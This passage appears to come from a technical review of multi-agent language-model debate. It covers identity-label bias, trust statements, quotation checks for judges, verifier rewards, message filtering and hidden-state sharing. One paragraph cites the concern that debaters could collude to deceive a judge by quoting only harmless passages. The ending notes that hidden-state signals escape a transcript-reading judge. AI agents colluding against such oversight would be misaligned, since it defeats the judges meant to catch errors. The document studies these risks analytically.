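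Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured both tendencies by removing the label that showed which message was the model's own. Their ordinary prompt introduced one message with "This was your most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's opinion. The anonymous prompt listed both as agents' opinions, in random order.

Conformity and obstinacy cover only cases where the reader and the other agent had given different answers. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the reader adopts the other agent's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. The reader can also move to a third answer, so the two shares may add up to less than 100%.

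A reader that often adopts the other answer is not necessarily biased, because it may have had little belief in its own. To separate the two explanations, Choi and colleagues model the reader as having some belief b in each answer and adding a weight w for each message it reads. If T is the total after this addition, then

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_other − b_own) + (w_other − w_own)]/T.

Suppose a reader has 4 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in the other agent's, and the two messages add 4 more. If the messages count equally, the reader keeps its answer with probability (4 + 2)/10 = 60%. If the other agent's message counts for 3 units and the reader's own for 1, the probability falls to (4 + 1)/10 = 50%. Conformity minus obstinacy rises from −20 points to 0, and the bias is this 20-point shift.

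The experiments treat the anonymous prompt as the case of equal weights. The identity bias coefficient is therefore conformity minus obstinacy with labels, minus the same difference without labels. It is positive when the label makes a reader defer to the other agent and negative when the label makes it favour itself.

Choi and colleagues tested five open models on four benchmarks. Each debate had five agents running on the same model, and each agent read one other agent's message. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so deference was much more common than self-preference. The table shows the results for exam questions in professional medicine.

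| Model | With labels: conformity, obstinacy | Anonymous: conformity, obstinacy | Bias coefficient, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3%, 39.2% | 39.2%, 54.9% | +30.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4%, 48.6% | 40.8%, 47.5% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9%, 27.4% | 49.8%, 47.1% | +40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0%, 19.2% | 51.2%, 48.8% | +58.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.8%, 38.2% | 50.9%, 47.3% | +20.0 |

Without labels, a reader cannot tell which of two messages from the same model is its own, so conformity and obstinacy should be equal on average. They were nearly equal for most models but differed by 15.7 points for Llama. Chance can evidently change these figures a lot, so the smaller coefficients on other benchmarks, several of them below 10 points, may not reflect real bias.

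One medical question shows how labels can lead an agent to defer. A Llama agent had correctly attributed a baby's diarrhoea to a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. The other agent also blamed milk sugar but chose fructose intolerance, a different condition. With labels, the first agent repeated its own correct reasoning, mentioned the other agent's opinion and switched to the wrong option. Without labels, it compared the two explanations and kept the right answer.

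### What anonymity changed

Removing the labels made agents less likely to change their answers, and it reduced harmful changes more than useful ones. With Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which agents gave up a right answer after reading a wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which they gave up a wrong answer after reading a right one fell by 14.9%.

Yet the groups' accuracy stayed about the same. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected because removing a label adds no new evidence. Belief in the right answer then stays the same on average, as in the mathematical model of Zhu and colleagues. That argument does not fully explain why accuracy did not noticeably rise when there were fewer harmful changes. Copies of one model probably disagree on few questions, and a majority vote can stay the same when one or two agents change their answers.

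Anonymity also did harm in some cases. Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept a right answer when responses were labelled but lost it when they weren't. In four, the agent weighted all the responses equally and settled on a wrong answer. In the fifth, it reasoned at great length and never stated an answer.

The bias was larger in the second round of debate than in the first. It was smaller when a Qwen2.5-7B agent faced four disagreeing agents instead of one, perhaps because four opponents are persuasive with or without a label. The figures in the table may therefore overstate the bias in the usual design, where every agent reads all the others.

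### What a reader loses without names

Names matter most when agents read the full history. Three agents debating the water main for three rounds produce nine messages. If the claim that the main can wait appears in three of them, an agent reading them without names cannot tell whether one agent made it in every round or each agent made it once. It also cannot tell that the agent now reporting a loss of 12% reported 18% earlier. Names matter much less when agents read only the latest round, as they did in this experiment, because each agent then appears once.

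A designer could keep the history traceable by giving every agent a fixed number without telling any agent which number is its own. Choi and colleagues shuffled the messages instead, so their results do not show whether fixed numbers would avoid the bias.

Names also let a reader discount an unreliable source. Suppose two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. One has been right 90% of the time on similar questions and the other 60%. The probability that the first is right is

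0.9 × 0.4/(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 86%.

A reader that doesn't know which agent wrote which message has no reason to go above 50% confidence. But a name helps only if the reader also has the agent's record. The system can use names and records without showing them to readers, by having code give the more reliable agent a larger weight in the final vote.

Choi and colleagues tested whether anonymity stops agents from learning from an expert. They told some Qwen2.5-7B agents to act as a doctor and others as a general assistant. When labels showed who wrote each message, agents reading the messages adopted the doctor's answer in 52.2% of disagreements and the assistant's in 64.3%. Without labels, both rates fell by a third.

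This is weak evidence that nothing is lost. The doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate alone, at around 80%, so readers had little to gain from deferring to the doctor. The paper's printed debate prompt also labels a message as another agent's, without saying that it came from a doctor. The samples may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with counts as low as 12 out of 23 and 9 out of 14.

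### Telling agents whom to trust

Besides naming the writer of a message, a system can tell readers how to regard that writer. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this by adding statements to the agents' instructions, leaving the rest of the debate unchanged. Each statement described how favourably two agents regard each other, how much they trust each other's claims, or how they respond to each other's proposals. The relation could be positive or negative and applied in both directions, and every agent could read all the statements.

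Two teams of three different models debated, one made up of small GPT models and the other of open models. Each model answered independently and then revised its answer twice, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and on the hardest part of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Two teams, two benchmarks and three kinds of relation gave 12 comparisons. Teams with only positive relations were less accurate than teams with no stated relations in 10 comparisons, equally accurate in one and more accurate in one.

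The clearest case is the team of open models on MMLU-Pro, with statements about how agents respond to one another's proposals. The table covers the questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

| Outcome after two revisions | All relations negative | All relations positive |
|---|---|---|
| All agents agree on the right answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| All agents agree on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |
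| The agents still disagree | 66.2% | 23.1% |

Positive relations doubled correct agreement but nearly tripled wrong agreement. When two of the three agents began with the right answer, the team ended up unanimously wrong only 1.9% of the time with positive relations, compared with 2.8% with negative ones. The additional wrong agreement must therefore have come from questions where the majority was already wrong or all three answers differed.

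Even stating that every relation was neutral lowered both accuracy and agreement, relative to no statement, in all 12 comparisons. Shen and colleagues recommend leaving such statements out when accuracy is the goal, unless a test on the actual task shows a benefit. More agreement can be useful in other tasks. In a simulation where agents shared a stock of fish, positive relations usually led to more sustainable fishing than negative ones.

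These relations did not depend on how reliable each agent was. A statement based on an agent's actual record would give readers information about its reliability, but the experiment does not show how they would use it.

### Checking quotations

A label can also describe the content of a message. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built a debate around one simple check. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or a model, saw the question, the two answers and three rounds of arguments, but not the story.

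Debaters put tags around anything they quoted from the story. Code then searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. It marked the quotation as verified if it found a match and unverified if it didn't. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and whose quotations went through the same check. Others saw only the question and the two answers.

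| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it.

The table does not show what the marks contributed, because both the debaters and the advisers had them. In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote, and it fell when they could only argue. Khan and colleagues attribute this to lying being easier in free argument than in quotations. But the test removed the quotations along with the marks, so it does not show the effect of the marks alone either.

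Khan and colleagues tested the marks more directly by altering them in finished debates on 150 questions. At first, the model judge's accuracy stayed about the same whether they removed the marks or changed "verified" to "unverified". They then rewrote the judge's instructions to explain the marks and stress their importance. With the new instructions, accuracy was high when they marked the wrong side's quotations as unverified and low when they did this to the right side's, so a judge that relies on the marks will also follow wrong ones.

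The judge in this experiment depended on the debaters for the facts. In earlier trials by the same researchers, where a GPT-4 judge had the same information as GPT-4 debaters, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. Most debates between agents are more like those trials, because every agent can read the whole question.

### Later debates with judges

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three studies, including that of Khan and colleagues, in which judges did worse with a single adviser who was wrong half the time than with two debaters. In one of these studies, human judges made many errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

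Changing how the judge is prompted has had mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that showing GPT-4-Turbo up to four judged debates as examples raised its accuracy by about six points. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports little effect from either such examples or asking the judge to reason step by step. Marking a quotation also doesn't fix a judge's other weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists preferences for answers in a certain position, for long answers and for the judge's own writing.

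Debate protects the judge only if each debater tries to expose the other's mistakes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge. Two such agents could agree to quote only harmless passages.

None of these findings isolates the effect of marking who wrote a message or whether it was checked. The study by Chen, Niu and colleagues comes closer because its successful version of debate included a quotation check, but that version's other new instructions may have helped as much.

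### Scores from a separate verifier

Code cannot check a chain of reasoning by matching strings, but a second model, called a verifier, can estimate whether the reasoning leads to the right answer. The verifier's score resembles an agent's stated confidence, except that it does not come from the agent that wrote the reasoning.

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains agents for debate using a verifier, which reads a question and a solution and scores the solution by estimating the probability that its final answer is correct. An agent's reward for a message is a weighted average of that message's score and the average scores of all the agents in later rounds, with later rounds counting for less. If a message scores 0.4, the agents average 0.8 in the next and last round, and that round counts half as much, the reward is (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.53. An agent can therefore earn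 credit for a wrong answer that helps the others find the right one.

Before this training, the accuracy of three agents built on Phi-3, a small open model, fell from 67.7% in the first round to 64.0% in the third on school maths. After training on a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, it rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. The training included no maths, so the gain probably came from the agents making better use of one another's messages. When Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned agents simply to imitate 1,280 debates that had reached the correct answer and scored well with the verifier, accuracy fell by about 11 points in each of the later rounds.

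The results of *MAPoRL* suggest that a verifier's scores contain useful information, but not that printing them beside messages would help a reader, because the agents never saw the scores. Even the ideal scores that Yoffe and colleagues printed, which worked like a verifier that never errs, helped readers only a little.

### What a mark does not establish

An exact quotation can still mislead. Suppose a report states that "the northern half of the main lost 18% of its water, possibly because of corrosion". A debater could quote only "the main lost 18% of its water", and the code would mark the quotation as verified, even though it turns a finding about half the pipe into one about all of it. If an honest debater got one word of the same sentence wrong, the code would mark that quotation as unverified.

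Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and noted the causes, sometimes more than one per case. In 74% of these cases with a single adviser, the judge had failed to draw out evidence the adviser withheld. In debates, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations (67%). In 26% of the debate cases, quotations could hardly show the right answer. An opponent can correct a selective quotation if it finds the missing words and supplies them.

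The reliability of a verifier's approval depends on how often the verifier errs and how hard the question is. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On easy questions, where agents are right 80% of the time, an approved answer is correct with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06) = 92%. On hard questions, where agents are right 40% of the time, the probability falls to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18) = 67%. The reader sees the same label in both cases, so the label doesn't show this difference.

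## Can a message be made shorter or richer without rewriting it?

Adding a label to a message makes it longer but leaves its words unchanged. A designer can shorten what agents read without rewriting anything, either by withholding some messages or by storing the originals and sending a short note about each. If all the agents run on the same open model, code can also send traces of the writing agent's internal calculations along with the text.

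### Withholding repeated answers

In the gem puzzle, agent A answers 225, and agents B and C both answer 595. In ordinary debate, each agent receives the other two agents' messages, which makes six deliveries. But B and C have no new answer to give each other, and A needs only one derivation of 595. If code withholds the repeats, three deliveries remain: B's message to A, A's message to B, and A's message to C.

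Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *S²-MAD*, built a debate around this rule. Code extracts the final answer from each message and discards the message if that answer matches the reader's own or one the reader has already received. An agent with no messages left skips the round. The agents work in groups that exchange summaries, and code filters those summaries the same way. The table compares this system with ordinary debate for five agents and four rounds.

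| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary → filtered | Tokens per question, ordinary → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 83.6% → 84.8% | 20,400 → 4,530 |
| GPT-3.5, competition maths | 40.5% → 40.3% | 23,400 → 11,400 |
| GPT-3.5, exam questions (MMLU) | 74.1% → 76.8% | 26,900 → 4,780 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 93.3% → 94.2% | 50,400 → 2,780 |
| GPT-4, competition maths | 78.7% → 77.3% | 70,900 → 11,200 |
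| GPT-4, exam questions (MMLU) | 90.8% → 88.1% | 61,700 → 4,710 |

The savings are largest when agents mostly agree, because there is then little left to send. Zeng and colleagues report an accuracy loss below 2%, but GPT-4 lost 2.7 points on the exam questions.

The groups, the summaries and early stopping also save tokens, so the table does not show the effect of the filter alone. A separate test on school maths with GPT-3.5 measured that effect. The whole system reached 85.6% accuracy with 4,730 tokens, and without the filter it reached 87.6% with 13,400. The filter removed about two thirds of the tokens and lowered accuracy by two points.

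Skipping the round mattered more, since accuracy fell to 80.8% in a version where agents apparently had to answer again even with nothing new to read. This fits the finding by Hao and colleagues that agents change many of their answers when merely asked to reconsider.

Comparing final answers is a crude way to test whether two messages repeat each other. B and C may have reached 595 by different methods, only one of which would expose A's mistake. A also no longer learns that two agents support 595.

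Code can instead compare whole messages using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Zeng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on competition maths. When code discarded only nearly identical messages, accuracy was 69.0%. When it also discarded loosely similar ones, accuracy rose to 74.5%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary debate, and the debate used 4,180 tokens instead of 78,700. The test was then so loose that most agents probably read none of the others' messages, so the result may be close to a vote on the first answers. The best similarity threshold also differed between tasks.

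### Why five copies persuade more than one

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), give a mathematical reason for withholding similar messages. In their model, a reader infers an underlying idea from the question and the messages, then answers according to that idea. Each message multiplies the weight of an idea by the probability that the idea would produce such a message:

weight of an idea = weight from the question alone × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

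Suppose the question alone favours the right idea by 4 to 1, and each message is twice as likely under the idea it supports as under the other. After five messages for the wrong idea and one for the right idea, the weights are 4 × 2 = 8 for the right idea and 2⁵ = 32 for the wrong one, so the reader has a 20% chance of following the right idea. With only one message for each idea, the weights are 8 and 2, and the chance is 80%.

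Estornell and Liu prove that as similar messages accumulate, a single idea comes to determine the reader's answer. The reader treats every copy as new evidence, even if all the copies come from one misconception the models learned in training.

But the same calculation shows that withholding copies can do harm. Suppose the question leaves the reader undecided, with five messages right and one wrong. The weights are 32 and 2, so the reader has a 94% chance of following the right idea. With one message of each kind, the chance falls to 50%. If the five agents worked independently, their agreement was evidence. The proof that choosing diverse messages helps assumes that at least half the agents share a misconception.

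### Choosing messages by distance

In practice, Estornell and Liu use sentence embeddings to choose the messages for each round:

1. Code collects every message written so far, including those from earlier rounds.
2. It keeps the half whose embeddings are closest to the question, as a measure of quality.
3. From these, it chooses the messages that are furthest apart, up to the number of agents.
4. A model lists the errors in each chosen message and corrects them with as few changes as possible.

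With six agents, the quality step keeps three of the first six messages, then six of twelve. The diversity step keeps up to six messages, so it cannot discard any until the third selection, when it receives nine. This may help explain why the method's advantage usually appeared in later rounds.

A message's closeness to the question is a doubtful measure of its quality, since a message can stay on topic and still be wrong. Embedding distance is also a poor measure of diversity in arithmetic, because different calculations have similar embeddings.

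The fourth step rewrites the messages, so it is hard to tell from the full method's results how much selection helps. Estornell and Liu also tested the steps separately, with four models on four benchmarks. Over ten rounds with six agents, selecting by diversity alone beat ordinary debate in only one of the 16 comparisons, and so did selecting by quality alone. Correcting the messages without selection beat ordinary debate in 11. Adding both selection steps to the correction raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

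In a test with 11 messages, models were more likely to give an answer when more of the messages contained it. Diversity selection, which kept only the five most different messages, reduced this effect. Making agents less likely to follow the majority evidently did not make them more accurate.

### *Hear Both Sides*

A language model can also choose which messages to pass on. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a filter model all the latest messages and the majority answer, and ask it for the agents "whose opinions differ the most from each other and from the majority vote". The filter outputs only those agents' numbers, and code pastes in their original messages. If the filter lists no agents, the code passes on every message.

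The debaters also receive two annotations. One is an uncertainty score for each message, the average negative log-likelihood of its answer tokens. The code never discards messages based on this score, so it needs no cut-off. The other is the previous round's majority answer. Withholding messages hides how much support each answer has, and the majority answer partly restores that information.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the filter with a formula for the value of correlated answers. If N agents make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined answers are worth as much as

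N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four agents are worth 1.6 independent answers and eight are worth 1.8. The formula explains why similar messages add little, but not why removing them should help, since eight are still worth slightly more than four. It also assumes that the agents have no shared bias, which is the case that Estornell and Liu worry about most.

The main experiment used four agents and two rounds of debate. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks covering arithmetic, school maths, formal logic, medicine, everyday knowledge and choosing the better of two replies.

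| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 41.0% | 49.4% | 58.3% | 63.1% |
| Vote without debate | 49.9% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 52.9% | 54.3% | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| Debate with uncertainty scores | 51.5% | 54.6% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| Debate with the last majority answer | 54.1% | 57.3% | 71.7% | 68.1% |
| Debate with the most confident half of the messages | 52.0% | 58.0% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
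| *Hear Both Sides* | 55.9% | 64.0% | 74.4% | 71.1% |

The full method had the highest average with every model, 2.1 to 9.7 points above ordinary debate and 1.1 to 6.0 points above a vote. With three of the four models, keeping only the most confident messages was worse than keeping them all. With eight Qwen2.5-3B agents, the full method averaged 68.0%, a vote 65.2% and ordinary debate 61.6%.

The comparison with voting somewhat favours debate, because Nguyen and colleagues report the better of the two rounds on each benchmark, which gives every debate method two chances and the vote only one. Scores could differ a lot between rounds, and with Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic, the full method scored 79.7% after one round and 67.3% after two.

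Further tests varied the selection rule on arithmetic and formal logic. These are averages over the two tasks and the two Qwen models.

| How the system chose messages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| It kept all of them (ordinary debate) | 45.6% |
| A model chose the most similar messages | 54.8% |
| A model chose the most certain messages | 54.6% |
| Code discarded repeated answers | 55.0% |
| A model chose the most different messages and retyped them | 51.4% |
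| A model chose the most different messages by number | 58.5% |

Choosing the most similar messages, the opposite of the intended rule, still produced about nine of the 13 points gained over ordinary debate, so disagreement explains only part of the improvement. The annotations and the shorter text may also have helped these small models.

The last two rows directly test the effect of copying. The filter applied the same rule in both, but accuracy was seven points lower when it wrote out the chosen messages instead of giving their numbers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to inconsistent formatting that lost information. Larger models would probably retype messages more reliably, but giving numbers would still require less output.

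The filter has to read every message, so it reduces the total reading only if it withholds more than one message on average. With four agents, it kept between 2.7 and 3.8 messages, and in three of the four settings the system read more than it would have in ordinary debate. With eight agents, it kept 5.5 to 6.1, which reduces the total reading by 11% to 19% if all messages are equally long. In the four-agent debates, each round took 3% to 14% longer.

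### The lone correct message

The greatest danger of selecting messages is withholding the only correct one. A rule that removes repeats by matching answers within a group cannot do this, because no other message in the group shares the correct answer. A filter model can withhold it, as can rules based on embeddings or confidence.

*Hear Both Sides* favours lone dissenters by design. In one example, three agents calculate 27 + 6 × 15 + 7 − 0 ÷ 22. Two answer 117 and one gives the correct answer, 124. Ordinary debate keeps the majority's wrong answer, while the filtered debate ends with 124.

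One example does not show how often this works, and none of these three selection studies reports how often the selector withheld the only correct message. This would be easy to count on a benchmark with known answers, by finding the rounds in which exactly one message is right and recording whether the selector keeps it. A selector that kept an average of 5.5 of eight messages at random would lose the right one 31% of the time, so a useful rule should lose it much less often.

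Even this count would miss some losses, because several agents may have the right answer while only one explains the step that other agents got wrong.

### Which parts of a message matter?

Code can also remove part of a message. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) collected 41,330 three-agent discussions and had GPT-4o label each passage as an answer, reasoning, a check, a reference to another agent's message, or a statement that the answer had not changed. They then reran the discussions with one kind of passage blanked out.

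Removing reasoning changed the answer from right to wrong on 5.7% of the questions, and removing references did so on 4.8%. Overall, removing reasoning or checks did more harm than good, while removing answers or statements of no change did more good than harm. Chun and Ahmed list changes in accuracy for each task, but some would put accuracy above 100% if read as percentage points, so the counts of individual questions are safer evidence.

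They then tried adding what was missing from messages. Their system told agents to include reasoning, a check and a reference to earlier messages, and it returned each incomplete message to its writer up to three times. The writer fills the gaps itself, so no intermediate agent has to guess what was meant.

This corrected up to 86% of failures on questions that the agents had answered correctly before the experimenters blanked out part of their messages. On questions that the agents had got wrong both before and after the blanking, it corrected an average of 4% to 30%, depending on the model and task. The test covered only failures, so it did not measure how many right answers the extra demands would turn into wrong ones. It also did not compare the method with simply asking the agents to try again.

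### A short note and a stored original

A system can store each message in full and give the other agents a short note with its number. An agent that wants the details asks for the message by number, and code pastes in the original. For the message about the water main, the note could read, "Message 4: yes, replace it this year. Cites a leak survey."

Code can assemble such a note from the answer line and the author's number, without a model rewriting anything. A note can omit the same caveat as a summary, but the agents can still recover it if they have a reason to look. This note does not indicate that the survey covered only half of the pipe. A label such as "contains an unsupported claim" would help.

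In the earlier example with six agents, four rounds and 500-token messages, the agents read 54,000 tokens in total when the latest round is copied. Suppose instead that each agent gets a 40-token note for each of the other five messages and opens one original per exchange. It then reads 1,200 tokens per exchange (five notes, its own message and the original it opened), and the total is 21,600. If every agent opens all five originals, the total rises to 57,600. Opening a message also usually takes another model call, which may process the rest of the input again.

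None of the debate experiments above tests this design, so the nearest evidence comes from systems that divide up work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends other agents to search for information. Each searcher has its own context window and returns only the most important findings. The lead agent stores its plan outside its context window so it can recover the plan if the conversation is truncated. At the end, another agent goes back to the source documents to find the passages that support each claim in the report.

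On Anthropic's internal research test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The test did not compare condensed findings with full records, so it does not show that condensed findings are better. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they use more tokens, about 15 times as many as a chat. It also considers them a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context, and most debates are tasks of this kind.

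### Sending more than the text

When an agent writes "18%", it may have given "12%" almost the same probability, but the text shows only the figure it chose. In *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, Tang, Su and colleagues (2025) keep the text and send some of the missing information with it.

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. As the writer produces a message, code records how the hidden state at a chosen layer changes from one token to the next:

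sᵢ = hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁.

When the reader processes the same token in the copied message, code adds this change to the reader's own hidden state. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the writer's state went from (2, 5) to (3, 1), the change is (1, −4), and a reader whose state at that token is (4, 2) would continue with (5, −2).

Tang and colleagues send changes because the full states also reflect the writer's own instructions and context, which could confuse the reader. In their tests, sending full states was always worse than sending changes and sometimes worse than sending text alone. They altered only one to three layers, chosen on a separate task, because altering every layer badly damaged the reader's performance.

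Two agents debated for three rounds, and each score is the average accuracy of both agents in the last round over three runs.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, text → text plus changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 90.6% → 91.8% | 83.3% → 84.5% | 93.1% → 93.4% |
| Abstract algebra | 45.8% → 51.7% | 28.3% → 30.2% | 71.0% → 75.3% |
| College maths | 36.2% → 44.3% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 63.5% → 69.5% |
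| Formal logic | 47.6% → 52.0% | 38.9% → 42.2% | 60.9% → 65.7% |

Sending the changes raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points. An older method, which replaces each token with a blend of the likely alternatives, did worse than ordinary text in eight of them. With Qwen2.5-7B on formal logic, sending the changes also helped in debates with three, four and five agents.

The size of the gain is less certain. The algebra, college maths and logic sets are small, and the main results have no margins of error. For Llama on college maths, the paper gives 22.7% and 24.2% in one place but 24.5% and 29.7% in another. No experiment added changes recorded from an unrelated message, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the writer's reasoning and how much from disturbing the reader's state.

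The method requires every agent to run on the same model, and the designer must be able to read and alter that model's hidden states. Like DebUnc's attention scaling, it therefore doesn't work with most commercial models. The method also sends much more data. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a 500-token message with changes from two layers carries about four million numbers.

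A person can still read every word of such a debate, but the agents also received numbers that the transcript does not contain. If an agent abandons its answer, those numbers may be the cause. A judge who reads only the transcript cannot assess their influence, and neither can a quotation check. Storing the numbers would preserve a record, but a person could not read them as an argument.
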